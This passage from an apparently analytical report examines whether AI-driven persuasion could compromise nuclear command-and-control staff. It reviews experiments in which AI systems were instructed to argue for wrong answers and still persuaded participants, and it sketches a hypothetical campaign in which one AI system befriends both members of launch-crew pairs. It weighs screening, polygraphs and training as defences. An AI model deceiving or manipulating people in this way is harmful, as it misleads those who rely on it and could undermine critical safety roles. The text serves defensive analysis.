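The trials of AI persuasion described earlier mostly report average effects, but two studies from 2026 also compared individuals. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI system for up to five minutes each. The researchers had told the system which answer to argue for, often the wrong one. In three of the study's four experiments, participants also filled in the Susceptibility to Persuasion–II questionnaire.

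People who scored higher on the questionnaire gave in more often, with the AI system 3.9 percentage points more likely to persuade them for each standard deviation they scored above the average. (About two-thirds of people usually score within one standard deviation of the average.) If the relationship is a straight line, an unusually susceptible person, two standard deviations above average, would give in about 16 percentage points more often than an unusually resistant one, two below it. That difference is real, but too small for a screening officer to predict what any one person would do.

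Need for cognition accounted for most of the predictive power. People who dislike effortful thought changed their confidence more, probably because resisting a fluent, detailed argument takes effort. Of the ten traits, only need for cognition had an effect that survived a correction for the number of traits tested, and only on changes in confidence. Its effect on whether people switched answers narrowly missed the usual significance threshold.

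People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject got more answers right but were no harder to talk out of them. A warning officer might therefore be wrong to think that experience protects him. The evidence is thin, though, because the participants were students and only 3 percent of the ratings were "advanced". A specialist with 15 years on the job might have been much harder to persuade.

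In the other experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither the Big Five traits nor knowledge of AI predicted how much an AI system persuaded people. Agreeable and conscientious people reported trusting the system more but were no easier to persuade. A certifying official who asked officers how much they trusted chatbots might therefore learn little about how easily a chatbot could persuade them.

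### Ten people in ten thousand

Even a much better test would mostly flag people who are not being manipulated, because manipulated officers are presumably rare. Suppose that ten of a program's 10,000 certified people are being manipulated, and that a test catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would find eight of the ten, but it would also flag about 500 of the other 9,990.

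Share of flags that are right = (0.80 × 10) ÷ (0.80 × 10 + 0.05 × 9,990) = 8 ÷ 507.5 ≈ 1.6 percent

A flagged officer would be 16 times as likely as the average officer to be a victim of manipulation, but would still almost certainly not be one. This is because of the low base rate, which is how common a condition is in the group being tested. The same base-rate problem made burnout a poor guide to which officers to suspend. All the numbers are hypothetical, and nobody knows how many officers, if any, are being manipulated.

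The invented test, which catches 80 percent of manipulated officers and flags 5 percent of loyal ones, is far better than any existing questionnaire. A correlation of .25 roughly corresponds to a gap of half a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. If manipulated officers scored that much higher than their colleagues, a cutoff that flagged 5 percent of loyal staff would catch only about 13 percent of the manipulated officers, or about one of the ten. To catch eight, the cutoff would have to flag about 63 percent of loyal staff. The invented test would require a gap of about 2.5 standard deviations, five times as large.

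A test could be more useful if officials used it only to decide whom to examine more closely. The table assumes that each further check is as accurate as the test and that its mistakes are unrelated to those of earlier checks.

| Stage | Manipulated people left | Others left | Share who are manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| After the test | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| After a second check | 6.4 | 25 | 20% |
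| After a third check | 5.1 | 1.2 | 80% |

After three checks, most of the people still flagged would have been manipulated, but the program would have cleared about half of all the manipulated people. It is also generous to assume that the checks make unrelated mistakes. A deceived warning officer who answers a questionnaire honestly will probably answer an interviewer honestly too, so he could pass every check for the same reason. A useful second check would have to look at something else, such as whether the officer's online friend exists.

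If each check took two working days, following up about 500 flags would take about 8,000 hours. That is about a fifth of the time that Air Force base staff spent running PRP for a slightly larger group in 2012, when units already complained that the program was too much work. If commanders repeated the test every year and its mistakes were random, it would wrongly flag about 23 percent of loyal people at least once in five years.

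### The polygraph

People have already had this argument about the polygraph. The machine records bodily changes such as heart rate while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the evidence on polygraphs after the Department of Energy began using them to test its scientists for spying. Their report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), works through an example with 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies.

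| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal people who fail | Spies who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive enough to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Strict enough to spare most loyal people | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

An agency can't have the advantages of both settings. The example also assumes a more accurate polygraph than the evidence supports. Its accuracy index of 0.90 means that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.50.

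The panel measured the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies of specific incidents, usually mock crimes. In those studies, examiners distinguished lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". Screening is harder because the questions are vague. A submariner asked whether she has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person may not know whether telling an online friend that she is tired after a long patrol counts. The panel also warned that a determined spy might learn to beat the test. Cuban agents evidently thought this was possible, since they had Ana Montes practice taking polygraphs.

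A National Academies panel advised the government not to rely on the polygraph to screen employees, according to *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the announcement of its review. The panel did see some use for the polygraph, because people who believe it works may be deterred from spying or may confess, whether or not it is accurate. If agencies used it at all, the panel wanted a failed test to lead to an investigation and never directly to a penalty. Doctors can follow a crude screening test with a better one, but the panel knew of no better test to follow the polygraph.

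The Department of Energy responded by cutting the number of scientists it planned to test from more than 20,000 to 4,500, according to an *Albuquerque Journal* editorial that NMSR (2026), a New Mexico group, quotes on a page critical of the polygraph. The newspaper wanted the department to abandon such testing altogether.

The accuracy of the polygraph is still disputed. Supporters now claim that a common form of the test is at least 90 percent accurate, according to *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019). Even if they are right, most people who failed would be loyal, because spies are rare. In a group of 10,000 people that included ten spies, a polygraph that was right about 90 percent of spies and 90 percent of loyal people would catch nine spies and fail 999 loyal people, so fewer than one in 100 of those who failed would be spies. An interviewer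 without a machine would probably do worse, since people can barely detect lies from a speaker's manner, according to *Lie Detection*, a review of the available methods.

The random polygraphs that some American command and control staff take are more likely to catch a recruited officer than a deceived one. An officer who is being groomed might react to a question about unreported contacts, but only if she already felt uneasy about the friend who was grooming her.

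### Circumstances and character

Many psychologists would object to using character tests to predict who can be manipulated, because circumstances often matter more. The results of Jones and colleagues support this. In one of their experiments, an AI system that had given wrong answers in four earlier conversations still persuaded 48 percent of people in the fifth when nobody had told them which answers were correct. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, the figure fell to 21 percent. That 27-point drop is larger than the 16-point gap between very resistant and very susceptible people.

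The comparison favors circumstances somewhat, because the researchers chose an extreme case where the system was wrong every time and the correction came immediately. Most people's circumstances vary less than that, but a deceived officer may get no correction at all.

Knowing that a source is unreliable may not protect people from it either. In another of the experiments, people who had seen an AI system give wrong answers every time rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet followed its advice in 61 percent of the final conversations. They had been unsure of their own answers beforehand. People who were right and confident were harder to persuade, so an officer who knows his job well and is sure of a fact has some protection, at least on that fact.

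An AI system that flattered a participant in its opening message had about two and a half times the odds of persuading them, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they can't show that it was the cause.

Circumstances also change after a test. Psychologists want a measure of a stable trait to give consistent scores, so a lieutenant who has divorced and moved to a remote base might score the same as he did before. His commander could not learn of these changes from the score.

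A defender of testing could reply that a weak predictor can still be useful when its mistakes do little harm. Suspending 500 innocent people would wreck a nuclear unit, but giving them an extra afternoon of training would not. If manipulated officers scored half a standard deviation above their colleagues, giving extra training to the top quarter of scorers would reach about 43 percent of the people who would later be manipulated, compared with 25 percent if the same number were chosen at random. That gain is worth having if training is scarce, but a commander who can train everyone doesn't need the test.

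Scores could also help commanders decide where to post people. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* reports that people in leadership positions, who tend to be conscientious and not especially agreeable, are less likely to fall for phishing. An officer who enjoys picking arguments apart might be a better choice than an equally qualified colleague for a job that involves judging doubtful reports. Using scores to assign posts requires better evidence than using them in training, because an officer who lost a post over a questionnaire could fairly complain.

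Screening with persuasion scales would also give applicants a reason to cheat. The volunteers who filled in the scales had nothing to gain by lying, but a candidate for a missile crew would quickly work out that he should claim to enjoy difficult problems and distrust advertising. The officers who scored as most persuadable would then include many of the most honest ones. The military would also have to protect the scores, because they would identify people whom the Air Force or Navy considered easy to influence. That information might be less useful to an adversary than it sounds. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes research in which political advertisements were more persuasive when AI wrote them to match people's personalities, but the effects on individuals were small.

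## What one manipulated person could do in a nuclear crisis

If ten people in a force of ten thousand were being manipulated, the danger would depend heavily on which jobs they held. American launch crews act in pairs or larger groups, and only on an order that they can check against sealed codes. A launch officer persuaded to start a war would still need a genuine order, or a convincing forgery, and at least one partner willing to act on it.

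One person could stop a launch more easily than cause one. An officer who came to believe that she must never fire could refuse to turn her key. Her refusal would defeat the Pentagon's aim that weapons go off whenever the President orders it, but it would affect at most the weapons her crew controls.

Warning officers, analysts and communicators can't fire anything, but they shape what leaders believe, sometimes alone. Four incidents show how much can depend on one such person. There is no sign that anyone had manipulated the people who made the decisions, although in one case someone probably tried to deceive them. The incidents therefore show how much influence these jobs carry, but they aren't evidence about manipulation. Because all four ended without a war, they also can't show how often such decisions go wrong.

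### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Early on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on the overnight shift at the center that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computers indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tensions were high, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017), because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing all 269 people on board.

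Petrov decided it was a false alarm, and he was right. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives the reasons he offered later. He thought a real American attack would begin with far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system. Ground radar, which was more reliable, showed nothing unusual, but it would have detected incoming missiles some minutes later than the satellites.

Petrov was less certain than his reputation suggests. He told the Associated Press that he had been "only 50/50", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). He was speaking 32 years after the event, and his account of his reasons may have become neater over time.

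Radar was the formal check on the satellites, and Petrov had to rely on his own knowledge until it could confirm or rule out an attack. There may have been other checks above him. *Stanislav Petrov*, a Wikipedia article reposted on RallyPoint, cites a 2006 statement by Russia's mission to the United Nations that nuclear retaliation requires several sources to confirm an attack. The mission had an obvious reason to be reassuring, but if the rule applied in 1983, Petrov could not have started a war just by believing his computer. He could still have told his superiors that the attack was real, and they would have had only minutes to find out otherwise.

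Suppose an officer in Petrov's seat had spent months talking to an online friend who convinced him that the Americans would start a war with a handful of missiles. He would be as loyal and sober as Petrov, but he would have lost one of Petrov's two reasons for doubt. In one of the AI persuasion experiments, people who were unsure of their answers often followed an AI system even after seeing it get everything wrong. An officer who is half sure is in a similar position. Manipulation could also have the opposite effect, if someone convinced a warning officer that alarms were always false.

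### A silent telephone call in Moscow

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, spied for the CIA and Britain's MI6 in 1961 and 1962. The CIA's *The Courier* (2022), an essay by the agency historian Randy Burkett, describes the material he supplied, including thousands of photographs of Soviet military manuals. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, American analysts used this material with aerial photographs to determine which missiles the Soviet Union was installing in Cuba and when they would be ready. Burkett thinks this helped President Kennedy choose a blockade over air strikes. One spy thus influenced a president's decision in a nuclear crisis, but he did so with accurate information that analysts could compare with the aerial photographs.

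Penkovsky also had a way to warn of a Soviet attack. According to Beachcombing (2010), a history blog, he would telephone, breathe three times, then call again a minute later and do the same. On November 2, 1962, Gervase Cowell, the MI6 chief in Moscow, received the signal.

Penkovsky could not have made the call, because he was in prison. CIA and Soviet accounts differ on whether the KGB, the Soviet security service, arrested him in September or on October 22, but both dates are before the call. He had told his interrogators how he exchanged material with his handlers, and the KGB ambushed the CIA officer who went to the hiding place.

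Cowell seems not to have followed the agreed procedure, which presumably required telling the ambassador. When the news reached CIA headquarters that morning, officials concluded that they had lost their agent, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. They were right, but they had to judge from the circumstances without a formal check, because a silent call contains nothing to prove who is calling. The timing probably helped, because the crisis was already winding down, and the same call would have been harder to dismiss a week earlier.

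The evidence for the war warning is weak. The details come from a blog and popular histories, and Burkett describes the arrests without mentioning such a signal. The caller's intent is also unclear. Spyscape's *Cuban Missile Crisis* reports a theory that Penkovsky tricked the KGB into sending a signal whose meaning it didn't know. The Daily Beast's *The Spy Who Saved The World* claims that he almost provoked the West into a preemptive nuclear attack. That seems exaggerated, since Cowell, his superiors and two governments would all have had to believe an anonymous caller.

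The case is still useful because months of accurate reports made the signal convincing. A nuclear officer who had trusted an online friend for a year might likewise believe one urgent message from the friend's account, even if someone else had taken it over. An adversary could also control the friendship from the start and tell the truth until it needed the officer to believe a lie.

### Leonard Perroots and the Soviet alert

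In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, then the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Forces in Europe, left an account of it in 1989, when he retired as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency.

In *End of Tour Report Addendum*, Perroots (1989) writes that on the morning of November 5 he read an American intelligence report that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany had gone on heightened alert three days earlier. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it ready at 30 minutes' notice, which would have meant at least 108 aircraft if the order applied to the whole force. His analysts thought that at least one squadron was loading weapons for a real war.

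Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the Soviets were probably reacting to the exercise. Minter could raise the alert level of his own forces and asked whether he should. Perroots advised him to wait because there was not enough evidence to justify a higher alert. Several days later the Soviet units returned to normal.

Perroots learned only later, from a report in December, that another Soviet air force had made preparations for the "immediate use of nuclear weapons". Soviet units had also secretly stopped flying, but the American warning system took about a week to raise an indicator, partly because a weekend and a Soviet holiday could explain the lack of flights. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, later reported that analysts in Moscow expected the West to attack from a particular stage of NATO alert, which the exercise was simulating when Minter asked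 for advice. If Perroots had known all this, he wrote, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given."

*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that a 1990 investigation by a presidential advisory board called Lieutenant General Perroots's decision not to recommend an alert "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Two CIA officials had already replied to Perroots in a memo, which the State Department published decades later as *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots*. They noted the paradox that he thought he had made the right judgment for the wrong reasons. They also discussed his worry that another officer in the same position might recommend an alert, with serious consequences.

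How close the two sides came to war is disputed. The advisory board believed that at least some Soviet forces were preparing to strike first or hit back. Skeptics can point to Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser. According to War on the Rocks, he recalled in 1988 that the President had seen such reports as part of a Soviet propaganda campaign. But a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should reassure them. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group, published copies of the Perroots memo and the CIA reply after the State Department deleted both from its official history.

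Whatever the Soviets feared, one piece of advice from Perroots could have put American aircraft on alert while Soviet aircraft were already armed, even though he had no launch codes and no weapon. Minter shared in the decision but was not much of a check, because he relied on Perroots, his intelligence chief, to interpret the reports and had no separate source that would have shown the advice to be wrong. By luck, the most alarming reports arrived too late to influence either of them.

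If someone had spent months convincing Perroots that the Soviets were planning a surprise attack, he could have recommended the alert in good faith, and the report on his desk would have supported him. His colleagues would have thought he was being cautious and doing his job.

### The Hawaii alert

At 8:07 on the morning of January 13, 2018, during a drill at Hawaii's emergency management agency, a warning officer sent a false alert to phones and broadcasters across the state, telling people that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill.

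The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, traced the mistaken Hawaii missile alert to a misunderstanding between the night and day shifts. A supervisor had played a recorded script, and the other workers understood it was an exercise, according to Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (2018). The FCC later advised agencies not to use "this is not a drill" in drills.

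Investigators were at first unsure whether the man had really mistaken the drill for an attack. Their final report concluded that he had, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The state agency fired him and said he had confused drills with real events before, according to Inside Towers' *FCC Considers Next Steps After False Hawaii WEA, EAS Alert*.

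His colleagues knew the truth, but the system evidently let him send the alert without asking them. The state had no plan for withdrawing a false alarm, according to Next TV's *FCC*. Officials recognized the mistake quickly but took 13 minutes to post a correction on social media and 38 minutes to send one through the alert system. The harm was limited to fear and confusion because the alert went to the public and not to anyone who could order a launch.

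The man did what a good warning officer should do if he believes a missile is coming. Someone who wanted to cause the same alarm would only have to convince an officer that one was coming. A careful supervisor could have acted on the man's earlier mistakes, but a deceived officer might have an excellent record.

### Which protections would survive manipulation

Different things prevented a mistake or limited the damage in these four cases. Some depended on the person's own judgment, which manipulation could weaken. The last column is an assessment of what would happen if someone manipulated the person in that job.

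| Person | What helped in the real case | Would it still help? |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov | Doubts about the satellites and about so small an attack; radar | The doubts might not, but the radar would |
| Cowell | Suspicion that his agent had not made the call | Only if other officials questioned the call |
| Perroots | Caution and missing intelligence | The caution might not, and missing intelligence is luck |
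| Hawaii warning officer | Colleagues who knew it was a drill | Yes, but only if he had to ask them first |

The best protection was evidence from outside the person, such as radar, and it worked only if someone had to consult it before acting. Careful selection might produce more officers like Petrov, but they would still need that evidence.

### Whether analysts count

The US manual's catch-all entry for critical positions covers people who could harm a "near-single-point-failure" element of nuclear command and control. That could include a technician who keeps a warning computer running. The entry fits an analyst poorly, because misreading the computer's output damages no equipment, even if the mistake has a worse effect on the decision.

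The neighboring entries don't clearly cover the analyst either. They include people who handle the codes that prove an order is genuine, people who can both use those codes and send orders, and people who prepare targeting materials. Nearly all of this work concerns orders going to the forces, whereas the analyst works on information going to the leaders. Perroots and his air analysts would probably have been outside PRP unless an official had designated their posts. Officials can do that under the manual, but they must also keep PRP positions to the minimum the mission requires. A state employee like the one in Hawaii would be outside the program.

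Most intelligence analysts hold security clearances, but a clearance would not have shown whether Perroots or the analysts who advised him had come to believe that a Soviet attack was near.

Bringing a few such people into PRP has some merit, because a certifying official would then have to know them personally and could suspend them at once over a serious doubt. But the suitability factors mostly concern problems such as drinking, debt and crime, and none would distinguish Perroots from an equally sober officer who would have recommended the alert. Extending PRP to every analyst whose work might reach a commander could also add thousands of people to an already burdensome program.

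### When two people trust the same source

Pairing people also protects less if one source can reach both of them. Suppose that each member of a pair has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, meaning that someone has manipulated them into helping with a harmful act. If the two chances are independent, so that one person's fate has no bearing on the other's, both are compromised in 1 pair out of 10,000. (All the figures in this calculation are invented for illustration, because nobody knows the real ones.)

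If the two chances are linked, the result changes. Statisticians measure the link with a correlation, which is 0 for independent chances and 1 if the two people are always compromised together. With *p* as each person's chance and *r* as the correlation:

Chance that both are compromised = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1, this gives 0.0001 + 0.00099 = 0.00109, or about 1 in 900. A correlation that most people would call weak makes the pair about eleven times as likely to fail as it would be with no correlation.

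| Correlation | Both compromised | If one is compromised, chance that the partner is too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 900 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100% |

The 10,603 people in PRP at the end of 2016 would make about 5,300 pairs. If each person's chance of being compromised were independent of their partner's, there would probably be at most one compromised pair. With a correlation of 0.1 between partners, there would be about six.

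A campaign would not have to be enormous to produce that correlation. Suppose a hostile group used one AI system to befriend both members of 9 percent of all pairs, and each person it befriended had an 11 percent chance of giving in. If nobody else was compromised, each person's overall chance would still be about 1 percent, but both members would be compromised in about 1 pair out of 900. An AI system might be able to keep up nearly a thousand friendships, which a human spy would struggle to do.

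Requiring a third person, as Pakistan reportedly does for some tasks, would reduce the risk by a factor of a hundred if each person's chance of being compromised were independent. All three would then be compromised in one case out of a million. If the same campaign reached whole groups of three, the figure would be about 1 in 8,300, and the third person would reduce the risk by a factor of nine.

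Rotating partners, which the IAEA recommends for other reasons, could separate compromised officers if a manipulation campaign had reached only particular pairs, because each would then usually work with someone the campaign had missed. Rotation would do little if the campaign had reached everyone at the base.

The calculation exaggerates the danger in one way, because two compromised people are dangerous together only if they want the same thing at the same time. An officer won over by an extremist movement and a partner paid by a foreign intelligence service might get in each other's way. But a single AI system in contact with both could give them the same false story on the same night, so this objection is weakest where the correlation between one officer being compromised and the other being compromised is likely to be highest.

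People on the same crew were not fully independent even before AI. They have the same commander, hear the same rumors and often live on the same isolated base. At Malmstrom, officers who were supposed to watch one another had cheated on the same exams. Minter and Perroots relied on the same incomplete reports, which would have misled them both if the danger had been real.

AI could lead two people to make the same mistake even if nobody intended harm. Suppose two warning officers each asked the same chatbot whether a doubtful report was plausible, and it gave both the same wrong answer. Each would take the other's agreement as confirmation. Radar would still help them, because its readings don't depend on what either officer has been told.

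## Tests of training, monitoring and reporting

Even if no test can pick out the officers who are easiest to manipulate, commanders can still train everyone, watch for changes and make it easier to speak up. Of these measures, researchers have tested training most thoroughly, because many employers already teach staff to recognize phishing emails.

### Anti-phishing training

Employers usually train staff to spot phishing by sending them a fake phishing email and showing a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system, during 2023. The hospital randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, which saw only an error page. Over eight monthly emails, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage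 points lower than the control group's.

The wording of the email affected whether employees clicked far more than the training did. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had not clicked on any of the first seven emails.

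Employees who had recently finished the compulsory annual security course did no better than those overdue for it. This result is the most relevant to nuclear duty because David Slater gave away secrets about seven months after taking his security courses.

One reason for the poor results is that people ignored the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were about 19 percent less likely to click later, though they may simply have been more careful people. A nuclear unit could make everyone finish, but finishing more of the non-interactive lessons went with *more* clicking. (Only people who kept clicking received several lessons, which may explain part of this.)

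*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports that in an earlier trial at a large company, 801 people with training and 647 without it clicked on two or more simulated phishing emails. Some people who saw the training page may have thought the company had protected them from a real attack.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result, a 52 percent fall in susceptibility within six to eight months. But this is a change over time, and emails vary so much in difficulty that a fall is convincing only when compared with results from an untrained group that received the same emails.

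Past behavior may be a better guide than the personality tests. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 phishing tests on 19,341 university employees. Of those who clicked on one email, 20 percent clicked on the next, compared with 9 percent of those who had not clicked. The researchers attribute most of that gap to lasting differences between people. Still, a commander who suspended everyone who clicked would mostly be suspending people who would have passed the next test.

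Phishing is also a limited model for grooming. An employee decides how to respond to an email in seconds and can learn to distrust the link in it. A communicator who is being groomed by an online friend may see no warning sign for months.

### Warnings about persuasion

Warnings about persuasion are more relevant to the manipulation of officers. Psychologists have long tried to "inoculate" people by showing them a weakened example of a manipulative technique so that they resist it later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which proposes such training for people who use AI, describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users. It also cites a 2010 review of earlier experiments, in which resistance extended to arguments the training had not covered. However, it is harder to doubt a friend than to resist a misleading video.

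In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a conversation with AI, some participants read a short notice that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in their political opinions by about 48 percent, or roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale.

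The notice did not noticeably reduce people's trust in AI generally. This matters for warning staff, who can't do their jobs if they doubt everything. But the researchers did not test whether the notice also made people resist accurate information, so it may have a drawback they could not detect.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. They varied only what participants saw before and during the conversation.

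| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying it as AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus its instructions to persuade them | 6.3 points |

The label alone made no difference, probably because 98 to 99 percent of participants in every group recognized that they were talking to an AI. Telling them the AI's purpose halved the effect.

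A hostile intelligence service would hide its purpose. Orchinik and Rand found that a general notice worked about as well as one that also told people which side the AI would argue. The military could therefore give officers a general warning without knowing who might approach them. But a warning about chatbots would not help an officer who believes her online friend is a person, so the warning would have to cover online friends of every kind.

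Both teams measured opinions immediately after one short conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the warning's effect may weaken as people get used to the message. Neither team tested whether a warning would help an officer who met a manipulative stranger months after reading it. Orchinik and Rand's paper has not been peer reviewed.

Warnings seem weaker when they come after the persuasion. In the book-buying trial in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, researchers told participants afterwards that a chatbot had steered them toward sponsored books. The share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points, though some may have liked the book. Corrections worked much better in the conspiracy trials, where they addressed specific false claims.

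### Continuous vetting

The US government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances every five years and those with Secret clearances every ten, according to Vergun's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. With a few exceptions, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) stopped offering these reinvestigations at the end of June 2026. It now relies on continuous vetting, which combines automated record checks with information from agencies and follow-up investigations.

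One source of records is Rap Back, an FBI service that reports arrests in real time (ClearanceJobs, *DCSA is Expanding Rap Back Enrollment Population*). Published descriptions generally also mention criminal and financial databases, but they disagree on the full list. For that reason, Jones does not give one in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a guide for people with clearances.

Roughly four million clearance holders were enrolled by December 2024, according to Defense One (2025). Everyone in PRP needs a clearance, so nuclear staff should be among them. Enrollment across the whole vetted federal workforce, including people without clearances, had reached 78 percent by mid-2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, written by the senior officials who run the reform.

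Jones calculates from the council's figures that continuous vetting produced about 1.13 new alerts per 100 enrolled people in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, a program the size of PRP in 2016 would produce about 120 new alerts a quarter. An alert means only that someone must review new information. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a recent quarter and rated 92 percent of them low-risk and 2 percent high-risk.

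The best evidence for continuous vetting is that many alerts reveal things nobody had reported. But the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* don't break the alerts down by subject or show how many led to someone losing access, so outsiders can't tell whether continuous vetting has ever caught a manipulated person.

Alerts also help only if someone follows them up. In spring 2026, the number of cases waiting for DCSA to resolve an alert rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. The council rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor", partly because of delays in improving the system.

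GAO, Congress's auditor, checked data from seven agencies for the spring of 2024 and judged 86 percent of the continuous vetting data inaccurate or incomplete. Agencies keep these records for oversight, so officials have a poor basis for judging how well the system works, though the finding doesn't mean that 86 percent of alerts were wrong. GAO also found that the Pentagon still had no reliable schedule for finishing the new computer system meant to run personnel vetting, which has been in development since 2016, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Warns of Ongoing Schedule Gaps in NBIS Personnel Vetting Program*.

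### Public posts and private conversations

Even if the system worked perfectly, it would detect only events recorded in the databases that DCSA checks. It could catch a recruited technician with unexplained debts or an extremist whom police had arrested. Slater's messages would not have appeared in those databases, and neither would an officer's conversations with a chatbot on his own phone.

Public social media is a partial exception. A 2016 directive from the Director of National Intelligence allows investigators to look at a person's public posts when considering them for a clearance. Investigators may not ask for passwords or befriend the person online to see more. The council's 2026 progress report does not mention social media, so it is unclear how widely agencies use this power or whether they check again after granting a clearance.

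Such a check could have found Vasillios Pistolis's online boasts about violence, but it would probably have missed Jack Teixeira's closed chat group. An officer who is being groomed usually has no reason to post about it, and a friend who wanted to stay hidden would discourage her from posting.

### Reporting by colleagues

Colleagues can notice things that no database records, but there seems to be no public trial of how often nuclear staff report one another. The nearest figures come from the university phishing tests. Employees clicked on about 12 percent of the fake emails and reported only about 6 percent, so most of those who did not fall for an email did not report it either. Reporting an email is easy and harms no one, but a crewmate who is reported can lose his job.

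In the university results, clicking on one email made people more likely to click on the next, but this effect largely disappeared after lessons that urged people to report suspicious emails or used emotion to hold their attention. People who had reported one email were about ten times as likely to report the next as people who hadn't. Some of them were no doubt just conscientious, but PRP instructors could try something similar by telling crews exactly whom to call about a strange online friend.

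### Silence about one's own problems

Some nuclear officers may avoid mental health treatment to protect their certification, but nobody seems to have published a survey of how many do. Pilots are the closest comparison, because they can also lose their duties over a medical disclosure.

In a survey of 5,170 American and Canadian pilots, 56 percent said they had at some time avoided health care for fear of losing their flying status, according to Wilford Hall, an Air Force medical center. A survey of 264 military pilots suggests that they avoid care or withhold information from their doctors more often than civilian pilots do, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. These surveys cover all kinds of health care, so a pilot who once put off seeing a doctor about his back counts the same as one who hid depression.

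The fear extends beyond pilots. More than half of the troops who consider mental health treatment worry that promotion boards or future employers will see their records, according to a RAND report described by Task & Purpose, a military news site. RAND found that these worries lead people to delay care and to keep quiet about mistakes at work or thoughts of suicide. *A Large-Scale Survey of Barriers and Attractors to Mental Healthcare Utilization* (2025) found that most active-duty members of the Department of the Air Force who report mental health problems don't seek help.

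Seeking mental health treatment is often less of a danger to a career than people think. Task & Purpose also describes a 2022 study of Air Force and Marine Corps personnel under the heading "No risk" for most people who seek treatment. Nuclear staff have more reason to worry. A patient who starts a new psychiatric drug may receive a medical profile, which can recommend suspension from PRAP duties, according to the 445th Airlift Wing's *P.T.S.D*, an Air Force article on why people avoid treatment. The commander sees the profile but not the diagnosis.

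An officer who avoids a counselor may be easier to manipulate. He goes without one of the few people trained to notice changes in his thinking, and he may take his troubles to a chatbot or an online friend instead. No study has followed nuclear officers to test this, but the possibility is a good reason to reduce the consequences of admitting a problem.

Civil aviation offers two models. The US aviation regulator has added three common anxiety and depression drugs to those it may let pilots take, according to Wilford Hall. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for prompt reports of unintentional violations. A similar rule could let a submariner who had told an online friend too much report it without expecting to lose her career.

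A promise not to punish officers should not remove every consequence. Hydari and colleagues found that employees who engaged with the lesson after clicking were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it. They think that training without consequences may embolden people. An officer who had revealed a patrol date would still need to be suspended while someone assessed the damage.

### The case for wider monitoring

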